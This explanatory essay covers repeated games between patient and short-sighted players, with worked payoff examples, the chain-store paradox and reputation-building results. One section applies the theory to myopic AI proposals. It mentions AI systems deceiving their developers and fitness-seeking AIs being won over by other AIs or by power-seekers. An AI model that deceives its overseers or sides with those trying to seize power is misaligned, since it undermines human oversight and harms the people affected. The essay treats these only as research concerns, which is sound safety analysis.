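# Short-Run Players Facing Long-Run Players in Repeated Games, and What the Theory Says About Myopic AI

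## The setting: one player who plans ahead and one who does not

A repeated game models a long relationship in which the same parties face the same decision each round and can base their choices on earlier rounds. Economists use such games to study price-fixing among firms, dealings between suppliers and their customers, and the credibility of governments. In the textbook version, all the players care about future rounds, but in many real relationships only one side does. For example, a restaurant that hopes to stay open for years may serve a tourist who will eat there only once.

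Game theorists call the restaurant a long-run player, who takes part in every round and values future payoffs. The tourist is a short-run player, who cares only about the current round's payoff. *Equilibrium Behaviors in Repeated Games* (2020) gives some standard examples: a firm selling to a stream of consumers, an established company facing one potential rival after another, and a central bank setting inflation. In each case, the long-run player would gain if the others could count on it to do something like work hard or fight every rival that enters its market, but when the time comes, it would rather avoid the effort or expense.

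Economists used this idea well before anyone had analyzed it in general. In *Repeated Games with Long-run and Short-run Players*, Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin (1990) cite Herbert Simon's 1951 account of employment and papers from 1980 on manufacturers' reputations for quality. They had not found a general analysis elsewhere, so they provide one.

### A single round

The one-round game that the players repeat is called the stage game. It consists of the players, the actions open to each, and each player's payoff from every combination of actions. The product-choice game is a small stage game that shows most of what matters, and *Reputation Effects* (Mailath, 2007) uses it to introduce the subject. A firm supplies high or low quality, and a customer buys a premium or a basic product. The first number in each cell is the firm's payoff and the second is the customer's.

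| | Customer buys premium | Customer buys basic |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm supplies high quality** | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Firm supplies low quality** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The two choose at the same time, or at least the customer cannot check the quality before she buys.

A player's best response is the action that earns that player the highest payoff, given what the player expects the other to do. For the firm this is always low quality, which earns 3 instead of 2 from a premium buyer and 1 instead of 0 from a basic one. The customer's best response is premium if she expects high quality (3 against 2) and basic if she expects low quality (1 against 0). She can work out the firm's incentives, so she expects low quality and buys basic, and each side gets 1. Low quality and basic is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices in which each is a best response to the other.

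Both players would be better off with high quality and a premium purchase, which give payoffs of 2 and 3. The game resembles the prisoner's dilemma in this respect, where two players each do better by cheating but end up worse off than if both had cooperated. In the product-choice game, however, only the firm is tempted to cheat. The difficulty is convincing the customer that quality will be high, because once she is sure of that, she wants to buy premium without any threat or promise.

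She can prefer premium without being certain of high quality. Let p be the probability she assigns to high quality. Premium is then worth 3p to her on average. Basic is worth 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p. Premium is the better buy when 3p > 1 + p, which means p > 1/2.

### Weighing the future

A long-run player uses a discount factor, δ (delta), to compare payoffs that arrive at different times. It is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the worth of a payoff next round relative to the same payoff now. When δ is 0.9, a payoff of 1 is worth 0.9 if it comes next round and about 0.35 if it comes ten rounds from now. The discount factor may reflect impatience or the chance that the relationship ends before the next round.

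Adding up an endless stream of payoffs this way gives a large total that is awkward to set beside the numbers in the table. Theorists therefore multiply the total by 1 − δ, as Wolitzky (2024), in *Repeated Games with Public Monitoring*, does in defining a player's payoff in the whole repeated game:

(1 − δ) × (u₀ + δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

Here u₀ is the payoff in the first round, u₁ the payoff in the second, and so on. The rescaling makes the repeated-game payoff a weighted average of the payoffs in each round, with a weight of 1 − δ on the first. A firm that earns 2 in every round therefore has a repeated-game payoff of 2.

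That weight explains much of what "patient" players, those with δ close to 1, can do. Suppose δ is 0.99 and the firm supplies high quality to a customer who buys basic, earning 0 instead of 1. This lowers the firm's average by only 0.01, and an extra 0.02 in every later round would more than make up for it. For a patient player, almost any loss that lasts a fixed number of rounds has little effect on the average.

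At the other end of the scale, δ is 0, so the current round has a weight of 1 and all later rounds have a weight of 0.

### The player who does not look ahead

Manea (2016), in *Reputation*, defines a short-run player as either a series of one-period players or a single very impatient one. The first could be a series of customers who each buy once and leave, and the second a single customer who comes back every day but never considers the future. Mailath acknowledges that treating the two as the same is a standard abuse of language.

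It does no harm because both follow the same rule, which is to judge what the long-run player is likely to do in this round and play the best response to that. The prospect of later rewards or punishments does not affect either customer, since the one who leaves has no later rounds and the one with δ = 0 gives hers no weight. The firm therefore cannot tell them apart by how they play. *Maintaining a Reputation Against a Long-Lived Opponent* (Celentani, Fudenberg and colleagues, 1996) calls the two assumptions equivalent. It also mentions a less obvious case, the player who cares about the future but is too small to affect how the game goes. One shopper among millions cannot change a supermarket's policy by what she buys, so she may as well choose what suits her today.

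The equivalence depends on what the players know. A short-sighted player can still remember the past, and Fudenberg and his co-authors assume that everyone who acts in a given round, including newcomers, has seen the history up to then. A newcomer can stand in for a regular who remembers every visit if she has read all the reviews, but not otherwise. Mailath and Samuelson (2013) note in *Reputations in Repeated Games* that a customer may also learn something about the firm's conduct from her own payoff. If she plays for only one round and tells nobody, that knowledge is lost, whereas a single myopic customer would keep it. Their model omits this difference, which is harmless in theory but may matter when the short-run player is one continuing system with a memory.

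Monitoring is how much the players see of past play. It is perfect if they see every past action, and imperfect if they see only noisy signals of those actions. In Mailath's example of imperfect monitoring, a restaurant meal can disappoint even when the kitchen has made an effort.

A short-run player does respond to incentives if the consequences come before its round ends. Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin show this with a prisoner's dilemma between one long-run player and a succession of newcomers. If both sides move at once, or if the newcomer moves second, the newcomer cheats in every round, so the long-run player cheats too. If the newcomer moves first, the long-run player can punish cheating within the same round, so the newcomer cooperates. The long-run player cooperates too, for the sake of its dealings with later newcomers.

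This is also why total short-sightedness differs from mere impatience. An opponent with some concern for the future will respond to rewards and punishments spread over several rounds. Celentani and his co-authors point out that in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a patient player facing such an opponent does better by playing tit-for-tat (cooperate first, then copy the other side's last move) than by always cheating. Tit-for-tat achieves nothing against a completely myopic opponent, because the rewards always come a round later and the opponent responds only to what it expects in the current round.

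Short-sightedness also limits what a player can threaten. A player's minmax payoff is the lowest payoff an opponent can force on a player who responds as well as possible. In the product-choice game, it is 1 for both players. The worst the customer can do to the firm is buy basic, and the firm still gets 1 by supplying low quality. If the firm supplies low quality, which is the worst it can do to the customer, she still gets 1 by buying basic, and basic gives her at least that much whatever the firm does.

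The definition has to change when the opponent is a short-run player, because she will not hurt herself to hurt someone else. Fudenberg and his co-authors illustrate this with a game in which player 1 chooses Up or Down and player 2 chooses Left, Middle or Right.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, 2 | 2, 3 | −2, −1 |
| **Down** | −1, 2 | 1, 1 | −2, −1 |

Right would hold player 1 to −2, but it gives player 2 only −1, when she could always get 2 from Left. A long-run player 2 might accept that loss for a while to change how player 1 plays later, but a short-run player 2 never would. The harshest punishment a short-run player 2 will carry out is Left, against which player 1 can secure 0 by playing Up, so player 1's minmax payoff rises from −2 to 0.

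Left is a best response for player 2 only if she expects player 1 to play Down at least half the time. When she plays Left and that expectation is correct, player 1 earns −1/2 or less in that round. Player 1 therefore has to take part in its own punishment, and its payoffs in later rounds have to make that worthwhile.

### What commitment is worth

In another version of the game between the firm and its customer, the firm first announces its quality publicly and cannot go back on it. If it commits to low quality, the customer buys basic and the firm gets 1. If it commits to high quality, she buys premium and the firm gets 2, so it commits to high quality. The customer gains more than the firm does, going from 1 to 3.

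The firm's 2 is its pure Stackelberg payoff, the most that a player can get by publicly committing to a single action before the other side responds. The name comes from Stackelberg's study of leaders and followers in 1934. For a leader with actions a and a follower with actions b, the definition reads

Stackelberg payoff = max over a of [ min over b in BR(a) of u(a, b) ]

where u is the leader's payoff and BR(a) is the set of the follower's best responses to a. The minimum inside the brackets is a precaution. If the follower has several equally good responses, the definition counts the one that is worst for the leader, so that the leader is not relying on luck.

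A firm might also commit to a mixture, supplying high quality with probability p and low quality otherwise. The customer buys premium as long as p is above one half. The firm then earns 2p + 3(1 − p), or 3 − p, which rises as p falls. So the firm wants to supply high quality as seldom as it can without losing the premium sale.

| Probability of high quality | Customer buys | Firm's payoff | Customer's payoff |
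|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | basic | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | basic | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| 0.51 | premium | 2.49 | 1.53 |
| 0.75 | premium | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 1 | premium | 2 | 3 |

The firm does best with a probability just above one half, where its payoff approaches 2.5, the mixed Stackelberg payoff. It can get as close to this payoff as it likes but cannot count on reaching it, because at exactly one half the customer is indifferent between the two products, and if she chooses basic the firm's payoff drops to 0.5.

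When the firm moves from constant high quality (the middle row of the table) to high quality 51 per cent of the time (the last row), it gains about half a point and the customer loses about one and a half, so their combined payoff falls from 5 to about 4. She still gets more than the 1 she would get with no commitment, and premium is still (barely) the better purchase. So commitment in itself need not hurt the short-run player. Pure commitment makes both players better off, and mixed commitment lets the firm keep as much as possible while leaving her just enough reason to go on buying premium.

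None of this is available to a firm that meets one customer once and cannot bind itself, because after any announcement it would still prefer to supply low quality. Also, if a firm randomizes its quality, customers may see what past buyers received but never the odds behind it. They have to infer the odds from a record of past sales, which a long-run player has.

### Short-sighted AI systems

Some AI safety researchers have proposed building deliberately short-sighted systems. They hope that a system which ignores later reward would not deceive its developers, since deception means giving up reward now for reward later. *Open Problems with Myopia* presents this argument and then raises doubts about it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, discusses training of this kind and warns that a naive version might leave AI agents unable to plan for the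 long term. The proposal addresses what a system would do on its own initiative, but not what others could do with it. The customer in the product-choice game doesn't scheme against anyone, yet the firm's plan still determines whether she ends up with 3 or little more than 1.5. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, an analysis of AI systems that mainly want to score well in training and evaluations, raises a similar worry that many such systems would be so easy to satisfy that other AIs, or people trying to take power, could easily win them over.

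## What patience obtains when everyone's aims are known

In the simplest case, the customers know the firm's payoffs. They know that it would rather supply low quality in any single round, so any gain from the firm's patience must come from repetition alone.

The standard result for patient players is the folk theorem. The textbook *Modeling strategic behavior* (2023) credits Fudenberg and Maskin with the first proof of the usual version, in 1986. If some pattern of play gives every player an average payoff above their minmax payoff, the repeated game has an equilibrium with those payoffs, provided that δ is close enough to 1 and a technical condition holds. An equilibrium is a plan for each player, covering every possible history, such that nobody gains by departing from it. The equilibrium is subgame-perfect if this remains true after every history, including those that nobody expected,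 which makes all its threats credible.

In the product-choice game, this allows a patient firm to exploit a patient customer. Suppose the firm supplies low quality in two rounds out of three and she buys premium every time. The firm averages (3 + 3 + 2)/3, or 2⅔, and she averages (0 + 0 + 3)/3, or 1, which is her minmax payoff. If the firm supplies high quality slightly more often than that, she gets a little more than 1, and she keeps buying premium because she expects the firm to supply low quality forever if she stops. With slightly different payoffs, *Modeling strategic behavior* shows that the firm can get close to 3⅔ from a patient customer, but never more than 3 from short-lived ones.

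A short-run customer escapes this trap. In any round when she expects low quality she buys basic, whatever that may bring later.

### The best-response constraint

The 1990 analysis by Fudenberg and colleagues starts from the constraint that, in equilibrium, each round's outcome must lie on the short-run player's best-response curve. This curve is the set of pairs in which her action is a best response to the long-run player's action or mixture.

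In the product-choice game, the firm's payoffs on the curve run from 0.5 to 2.5. Both extremes occur when the firm mixes evenly between its two actions, because either product is then a best response for the customer. Without the restriction to the curve, the firm's payoff could be anywhere from 0 to 3.

The constraint changes the folk theorem in two places. The feasible payoffs are now only those that the long-run player can average from points on the curve. The minmax payoff also has to respect the constraint:

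minmax = min over β in B of [ max over a of u(a, β) ]

Here a is the long-run player's action, β is the short-run player's action or mixture, and B contains every β that is a best response to something the long-run player might do. Restricting β to B excluded Right in the earlier game with Left, Middle and Right. In the product-choice game, the firm's minmax payoff is still 1 under this restriction, because buying basic is a best response to low quality.

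These limits hold in every equilibrium, whatever the long-run player's δ. Its average payoff cannot exceed the highest payoff on the curve, because every round is on the curve. Its average also cannot fall below the minmax payoff, because the player could always ignore the future and play its best response in each round, which earns at least that much.

Fudenberg and colleagues prove that a patient enough player can get any payoff between the limits if the others can observe its mixtures. The firm could then earn as much as 2.5. It could reach exactly 2.5 because an equilibrium may specify that an indifferent customer buys premium, whereas a Stackelberg leader cannot count on the customer to do so.

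### Seeing the odds or only the product

A player's mixture is observable if others can check afterwards how the player randomized. If a firm tossed a coin to decide its quality, for example, customers would have to be able to inspect the toss. They would then know if the coin came up for high quality and the firm shipped low, and later customers could stop buying the premium product.

Customers usually see only the product, so they can't tell whether low quality came from an honest coin toss or from a firm that ignored the coin. The firm gains 1 immediately whenever it ships low quality. It will toss honestly only if high and low quality give it the same total payoff, so shipping low quality must reduce its later payoffs by the equivalent of 1.

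This hardly matters among long-run players. They don't need to mix while everyone keeps to the plan, only when punishing, and they don't have to punish if the threat works. But a firm that wants a payoff above 2 from short-run customers has to mix all the time, so some punishment has to follow low quality even when the firm has been honest.

Suppose that the firm mixes evenly and customers buy premium. After each low-quality product, a public lottery decides whether the arrangement ends, in which case the firm supplies low quality and customers buy basic from then on. The lottery ends it with probability (1 − δ)/δ, which is 1/9 when δ is 0.9. If the firm expects to average 2 for as long as the arrangement continues, its two options are worth

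high quality: 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 2 = 2

low quality: 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × (8/9 × 2 + 1/9 × 1) = 2

The firm is indifferent, as it has to be, and its payoff from the whole game is 2. It averages 2.5 a round while the arrangement lasts, but the lottery is certain to end it eventually, even if the firm always tosses its coin honestly. More patience doesn't raise the payoff above 2. When δ is 0.99, the lottery needs only a 1/99 probability of ending the arrangement, but the bad rounds that follow count for more.

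No equilibrium gives the firm an average payoff above 2, so 2.5 is out of reach at any δ below 1. When the firm mixes in equilibrium, it is indifferent between high and low quality, so it would lose nothing by supplying high quality in all of those rounds. It would then earn at most 2 in every round with high quality, and 1 in the remaining rounds, where customers buy basic because low quality is certain.

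Fudenberg and colleagues give the bound for any game with one long-run player:

v* = max over (α, β) with β in BR(α) of [ min over a in supp(α) of u(a, β) ]

Here α is the long-run player's action or mixture, BR(α) is the set of best responses to it, and supp(α) is the set of actions that α uses with positive probability. A mixture's value is only the payoff from its least profitable action. The candidates in the product-choice game are as follows.

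| Firm's choice | Customer buys | Payoff from high | Payoff from low | Lowest payoff in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always high | premium | 2 | not used | 2 |
| Mixture, mostly high | premium | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Mixture, mostly low | basic | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Always low | basic | not used | 1 | 1 |

An even mixture counts for 2 if the customer buys premium and for less otherwise, so it does not raise the maximum, and v* is 2. Every payoff from the minmax payoff up to v* is an equilibrium payoff for a patient enough player, so the firm's equilibrium payoffs range from 1 to 2.

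The upper end is also the firm's pure Stackelberg payoff. *Equilibrium Behaviors in Repeated Games* notes that the two are equal in the standard models of entry deterrence and monetary policy as well. In general, though, v* can be higher, as in this example from Fudenberg and colleagues:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 4, 0 | 0, 1 | −1, −100 |
| **Down** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 0, 3 |

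If player 1 commits to Up, player 2 chooses Middle, and if player 1 commits to Down, player 2 chooses Right, so player 1 gets 0 either way. An even mixture of Up and Down makes Left a best response and earns player 1 an average of 3. When short-run players see only player 1's actions and not the probabilities, the mixture is worth 2, the payoff from Down against Left. That is still more than player 1 gets by committing to either action.

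The bound disappears only for a player who gives every round equal weight. Such a player loses nothing from a finite punishment, and if it randomizes honestly, its good and bad luck even out over infinitely many rounds. Fudenberg and colleagues show that it can get every payoff that observable mixtures would allow, so the firm's highest payoff jumps from 2 when δ is just below 1 to 2.5 when all rounds count equally.

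### An equilibrium that gives the firm 2

The simplest way for the firm to earn 2 is a plan called grim trigger. The firm supplies high quality and customers buy premium as long as every past product was high quality. After the first low-quality product, the firm supplies low quality and customers buy basic forever.

If the firm keeps to the plan, it gets 2. If it cheats, it earns 3 once and 1 in every later round, which comes to 3(1 − δ) + δ, or 3 − 2δ. It prefers to keep to the plan when

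2 ≥ 3 − 2δ, which means δ ≥ 1/2

A firm with a δ of 0.9 would get only 1.2 by cheating. With a δ of 0.4 it would get 2.2, which is more than it gets by following the plan, so the plan would fail. The threat is credible because the single round is in equilibrium when the firm chooses low quality and the customer chooses basic, so after a lapse neither side has a reason to choose anything else.

No other equilibrium gives the firm 2 at a δ below one half. To average 2, the firm has to earn 2 from a premium buyer in the first round, when it could earn 3 by cheating that buyer. The worst punishment that can follow is its minmax payoff of 1 in every later round, which grim trigger already imposes.

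After a lapse, each customer buys basic because she expects low quality in her own round, not because she wants to discipline the firm. So the plan works even with customers who care nothing about the firm's later conduct, as long as they know its record.

Some games have no such convenient punishment. *Modeling strategic behavior* changes the payoffs so that the firm earns 2 from high quality and 0 from low when the customer buys basic, and 3 from high quality and 4 from low when the customer buys premium. The threat of low quality for ever is no longer credible, but a single round of it can serve as the punishment. After a lapse, the firm has to supply low quality to a basic buyer once, earning 0, and then customers go back to premium. If it supplies high quality instead, it faces the same penalty in the next round. A δ of 1/3 is enough to stop the firm from cheating, but the firm accepts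 the penalty only if δ is at least 2/3.

For payoffs between 1 and 2, Fudenberg and colleagues describe plans in which the short-run players track the firm's earnings. With a target of 1.5, customers compare what the firm has earned so far with what it would have earned at 1.5 a round. They buy premium and get high quality while the firm is behind, and buy basic and get low quality while it is ahead. At first, the two kinds of round roughly alternate. A firm that cheats a premium buyer gets further ahead, so it has to wait longer for the next premium buyer.

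### When customers see only reviews

These plans depend on customers learning the true quality of every past product. Suppose customers see only a public review, which is good two times in three after high quality and one time in three after low. Low quality then raises the chance of a bad review from one third to two thirds, so to cancel the firm's gain of 1, each bad review has to cost it 3 in the present value of later profits. An honest firm also gets a bad review one time in three, which costs it 1 a round on average and lowers its payoff from 2 to 1, the same as it could earn without customers' trust. Mailath and Samuelson report that with reviews this noisy, the only equilibrium outcome is that the firm makes low quality and customers buy the basic product in every round, however patient the firm is. If the reviews were right nine times in ten, the same calculation would put the firm's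 maximum payoff at 1.875.

The firm would therefore benefit if others had better information about its conduct. *Efficiency and Observability with Long-Run and Short-Run Players* (1994) finds more broadly that a long-run player's highest equilibrium payoff is generally greater when others observe its realized actions.

### Which equilibrium?

Even with perfect monitoring and a very patient firm, every payoff from 1 to 2 remains possible for the firm. At any δ, there is an equilibrium in which the firm always produces low quality and customers always buy the basic product, and the firm cannot be sure of escaping it by producing high quality. Mailath and Samuelson point out that the game remaining after any history is identical to the original one. Even if the firm had produced high quality for a thousand rounds, earning 0 each time because customers bought the basic product, the next customer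 would have no reason within the theory to expect anything but low quality.

Fudenberg and colleagues do not try to predict which equilibrium will occur. With only one long-run player, they consider the equilibrium that player likes best a natural candidate, but they support this with models in which the short-run players are slightly unsure what the long-run player wants.

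## How a small doubt lets the patient player build a reputation

In the games so far, customers know exactly what the firm wants, so they learn nothing from its record about what it will do next. The work that dropped this assumption began with a puzzle about a chain of shops.

### The chain-store paradox

Selten (1974), in *The Chain Store Paradox*, imagined a chain with a branch in each of 20 towns. In every town, one local rival may open a competing shop. The rivals decide one after another, and each knows what happened in the earlier towns. When a rival enters, the chain can fight it with ruinously low prices or accommodate it and share the market. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, give the payoffs in general form. With convenient numbers, they look like this:

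| | Rival's payoff | Chain's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Rival stays out** | 0 | 2 |
| **Rival enters, chain accommodates** | 0.5 | 0 |
| **Rival enters, chain fights** | −0.5 | −1 |

A fight costs the chain 1, and every rival that stays away is worth 2 to it. It seems sensible to fight the first few rivals to deter the rest. Near the end, with few towns left to protect, the chain would have less reason to fight.

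Reasoning backwards from the last town gives a different answer. In the 20th town the chain has no later rival to deter, so it accommodates, and the rival enters whatever happened in earlier towns. Fighting in the 19th town therefore cannot deter the 20th rival, so the chain accommodates in the 19th town too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town. All 20 rivals enter, the chain never fights, and it earns nothing.

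Selten called this a "disturbing disagreement" between plausible behaviour and game-theoretic reasoning, and thought a theory of limited rationality was needed to explain how people act. In *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games*, Wolitzky (2024) asks what the 101st of 1,000 rivals should do if the first 100 all entered and the chain fought every one of them. The rival should enter according to backward reasoning, even though that reasoning has just failed 100 times in a row.

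Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, attribute the problem to the rivals' certainty. Everyone knows that the chain does best to accommodate, and everyone knows that everyone else knows it. A rival that is certain of this will keep expecting accommodation no matter how many fights it sees.

With infinitely many towns, the backward argument would have no last town to start from. Milgrom and Roberts show that deterrence is then an equilibrium, but only one of many. The earlier game between the firm and its customers also had many equilibria.

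### A one-in-ten chance of a tough chain

Kreps and Wilson make one change to Selten's game. The rivals now think there is a small probability, say 1/10, that the chain is tough, meaning it enjoys fighting and will fight every rival. Otherwise it is an ordinary chain with the payoffs in the table. The chain's reputation is the probability the rivals assign to its being tough. If it ever accommodates, its reputation drops to zero for good.

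Backward reasoning now gives a different result. In the last town an ordinary chain accommodates, so the rival expects a fight with probability p, the chain's reputation. The rival's expected payoff from entering is 0.5 − p, so it stays out if p is above 1/2.

Suppose that p is below 1/2 in the second-last town. In equilibrium, an ordinary chain must then randomize between fighting and accommodating. If it always fought, the last rival would learn nothing from a fight and would enter anyway, so the chain would lose 1 for no benefit. If it always accommodated, a single fight would prove that it was tough and keep the last rival out, so an ordinary chain could lose 1 by fighting and then gain 2. The chain therefore fights just often enough that a fight raises its reputation to exactly 1/2, where the last rival is indifferent. By Bayes' rule, the reputation after a fight is p divided by the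 total probability of a fight, so that total must be 2p. The rival in the second-last town stays out if 2p is above 1/2, which means p > 1/4.

Each additional town halves the threshold again, to 1/8 with three towns left and 1/16 with four. A reputation of 1/10 lies between these two values, so the first 17 rivals stay out and only the last three might enter. An ordinary chain expects to earn 34 in total, compared with 0 without the doubt. With 1,000 towns, still only the last three rivals might enter, and the chain would average 1.994 a town. Kreps and Wilson call it remarkable how little doubt this takes. If the rivals see only one chance in a thousand that the chain is tough, all but the last nine stay out.

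No rival enters the first 17 towns, so the ordinary chain doesn't have to fight, and its reputation stays at 1/10. The rivals stay out because they expect that even an ordinary chain would fight to protect its profits in the remaining towns.

The third-last rival enters. An ordinary chain then fights with probability 1/3, so the total probability of a fight is 0.4, and a fight raises the chain's reputation to 1/4. The next rival is then indifferent between entering and staying out, and stays out half the time. This is worth 1 to the chain, which exactly offsets its loss from fighting. If the chain accommodates instead, the remaining rivals know it is ordinary and enter.

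This works only if the chain is somewhat patient. With these payoffs, an ordinary chain accommodates its first rival if it values profit in the next town at less than a third of profit in this one.

The tough chain in this model has preferences, so even if it enjoys fighting, it might accommodate if rivals took a fight as a sign of weakness. Kreps and Wilson rule this out by assuming that fighting never lowers a reputation. Milgrom and Roberts instead assume the rivals slightly suspect that the chain follows a fixed rule, such as fighting every time, regardless of the consequences. Game theorists now call a player of this kind a commitment type, and most later work uses commitment types.

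The rivals' doubt can be even weaker than this. Kreps and Wilson credit Milgrom with the observation that every rival might know the chain is ordinary but be unsure whether the others know. The chain may then still fight to impress the others, so each rival has reason to stay out.

*Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) applies the idea to a game where backward reasoning again rules out cooperation. A small chance that the other side is committed to tit-for-tat is enough for both players to cooperate until the last few rounds.

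As evidence from real markets, Milgrom and Roberts mention the "fighting ships" that shipping lines used against newcomers in the early twentieth century, though they admit it is hard to tell whether the lines aimed to deter later entrants. Their more direct example is IBM's response to makers of compatible equipment. A published account suggests that IBM feared a mild response would encourage others to enter. A lack of price wars would not count against the theory, because in the model a chain that deters its rivals rarely has to fight.

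These results also depend on which commitment type the rivals suspect. A small chance that the chain always accommodates, for instance, would change nothing. Wolitzky describes a 1986 theorem by Fudenberg and Maskin showing that, when all the players are long-run, a suitably chosen type can support almost any outcome that is better for everyone than the one-round equilibrium. A firm prediction required a result that would hold when the short-run players suspect many different types at once.

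### Counting the customers who guess wrong

Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, look for a payoff that the long-run player can be sure of in every equilibrium, because working out the equilibrium for every possible mixture of types would be hopeless. They suppose that the short-run players see every past action and give some positive probability, however small, to a commitment type that always plays the pure Stackelberg action. A sufficiently patient long-run player then gets nearly its pure Stackelberg payoff in every Nash equilibrium.

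The proof for the product-choice game is short enough to give in full. Suppose customers assign probability 0.01 to the firm being committed, meaning that it supplies high quality in every round. The firm is actually ordinary, with the usual payoffs. Let μₜ be its reputation at the start of round t, and let Pₜ be the probability that the round-t customer assigns to receiving high quality. Pₜ accounts for every type of firm she thinks possible, including an ordinary firm that chooses to supply high quality.

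Take any equilibrium, and suppose that the ordinary firm ignores its part in it and supplies high quality in every round. After each round the next customer updates by Bayes' rule:

μₜ₊₁ = μₜ / Pₜ

The numerator is simply μₜ because a committed firm supplies high quality with certainty. Since Pₜ is at most 1, the reputation never falls.

A customer buys the basic product only if Pₜ is 1/2 or less. In any round when that happens, the firm's high quality surprises her, and dividing by Pₜ at least doubles the reputation. If every customer guessed wrong for as long as possible, the reputation would climb at least this fast:

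0.01 → 0.02 → 0.04 → 0.08 → 0.16 → 0.32 → 0.64

A seventh doubling would take it to 1.28, and no probability can exceed 1. So at most six customers ever buy the basic product, whichever equilibrium the others are playing. For a general prior μ and a short-run player whose response switches at probability q, k wrong responses require μ/qᵏ ≤ 1, and therefore

k ≤ log μ / log q

Here q is just above one half, so that it covers the customer who is exactly indifferent, and the formula gives 6.6.

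The firm earns 0 from a customer who buys basic and 2 from everyone else. The worst timing for the firm is to have all six wrong responses at the start, when they count most. Its average payoff is then

(1 − δ⁶) × 0 + δ⁶ × 2

which is about 1.88 when δ is 0.99. That is what the firm can secure by copying the committed type. Its equilibrium plan must give it at least as much, since otherwise it would drop the plan and copy. This completes the proof.

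The same calculation for other priors and discount factors gives these guarantees:

| Prior probability of a committed firm | Wrong responses at most | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.99 | δ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 6 | 1.06 | 1.88 | 1.99 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13 | 0.51 | 1.76 | 1.97 |
| 1 in a million | 19 | 0.27 | 1.65 | 1.96 |

A guarantee below 1 is of no use to the firm, which can always earn 1 by supplying low quality. But the guarantee falls slowly as the doubt shrinks, because the number of wrong responses depends on the logarithm of the prior. Making the prior 10,000 times smaller only roughly triples that number. For any fixed δ, the guarantee still vanishes as the prior goes to zero, so a smaller doubt requires a more patient firm.

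The effect is clearest in the equilibrium where the firm supplies low quality forever and customers always buy basic. If customers were certain that the firm was ordinary, even a thousand rounds of high quality would not change what they buy. Now suppose they assign probability 0.01 to a committed firm and expect an ordinary one to supply low quality for certain. Then Pₜ is 0.01, and one high-quality product raises the firm's reputation from 0.01 to 1. The firm gives up 1 in the first round and earns 2 in every later round, so low quality forever is no longer an equilibrium for a patient firm. Reputation can climb slowly, by doublings, only if customers think an ordinary firm would also supply high quality nearly half the time.

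Wolitzky points out that the firm only has to convince customers that it will supply high quality, whatever they think its reasons are. They need not come to believe that it is committed. Under the grim trigger plan, an ordinary firm also supplies high quality every time, so seeing high quality doesn't change the probability customers assign to the firm being committed, which stays at 0.01. They still buy premium because they expect high quality.

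Mailath and Samuelson stress that the bound depends on the prior only through the probability of the type that the firm copies. Customers may also suspect any number of other types, however strange, without changing the bound. According to Wolitzky, the bound does not require a full equilibrium, only that the customers respond optimally to some strategy of the ordinary firm and that the firm responds optimally to them.

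A known last round makes little difference either. If a firm and its customers play the product-choice game exactly 1,000 times and the customers have no doubts, backward reasoning leads the firm to supply low quality and the customers to buy the basic product in every round, as in the chain-store game. With a 1 per cent doubt, at most six of the 1,000 customers buy the basic product from a firm that always supplies high quality. The firm can therefore count on an average payoff of at least 1.988 per round if it weights all rounds equally.

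The count depends on customers being short-sighted. A short-sighted customer buys premium as soon as she thinks high quality is likely enough, while a patient one might hold back for fear of how the firm would react later. The count also depends on each wrong response exposing the firm's conduct. Levine and Fudenberg warn that their result needs modifying when the two sides do not move simultaneously. For example, if customers could refuse to buy, nobody would see what quality the firm would have supplied, and its reputation might never change. This problem does not arise in the chain-store game, because the rival's wrong response is to enter, which gives the chain a chance to fight.

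### Mixed commitments and noisy records

A firm that always supplies high quality can get 2, but a firm that could commit to randomizing between high and low quality would get nearly 2.5. Suppose customers also give some probability to a committed type that supplies high quality with probability 2/3. If they believed the firm was this type, they would buy premium, and the firm would average 2⅓.

A firm builds its reputation more slowly when it copies a type that supplies high quality with probability 2/3. The simple count fails, because the firm sometimes supplies low quality and its reputation may then fall. If a customer expects high quality with probability 1/2, a high-quality product multiplies the reputation for being this type by (2/3)/(1/2), or 4/3. A low-quality product multiplies it by (1/3)/(1/2), or 2/3. High quality comes twice as often as low quality, so the reputation tends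 to rise despite the setbacks.

The same problem arises when the firm always supplies high quality but customers see only reviews. Fudenberg and Levine (1992) cover both cases in *Maintaining a Reputation when Strategies are Imperfectly Observed* and derive lower and upper bounds on the long-run player's payoff. As δ approaches 1, both bounds converge to the mixed Stackelberg payoff in nearly all games where the record lets customers distinguish the firm's possible mixtures. This convergence also requires that there be commitment types close to every mixture.

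Their proof uses advanced probability theory. Olivier Gossner found a simpler one in 2011, which Mailath and Samuelson present. It measures how badly a customer predicts what she is about to see. If outcomes really occur with probabilities p(x) and she expects them with probabilities r(x), her error is the relative entropy

d(p‖r) = sum over x of p(x) × log [p(x)/r(x)]

with natural logarithms. It is zero when her prediction is exactly right and positive otherwise.

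Suppose that the firm copies a committed type with prior probability μ, and consider any record of play that might result. The customers think that the firm is of this type with probability μ, so they must give the record at least μ times the probability it really has. The ratio of the true probability to the one they expect is therefore never more than 1/μ, and their error in predicting the whole record is at most −log μ. This total is also the sum of the expected errors in the separate rounds. Over the whole game, then,

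sum of expected errors ≤ −log μ

For a prior of 0.01 the right-hand side is 4.6, and the customers' total error can't exceed this however long the game lasts. A customer buys basic only if she expects high quality with probability 1/2 or less. If the firm always supplies high quality, each such purchase adds at least log 2, or 0.69, to the total error. Dividing 4.6 by 0.69 gives 6.6, the same limit as before. If the firm copies the two-in-three type, a purchase of basic may add only about 0.057, because even odds are close to two in three, and the limit on the expected number of wrong responses rises to 81.

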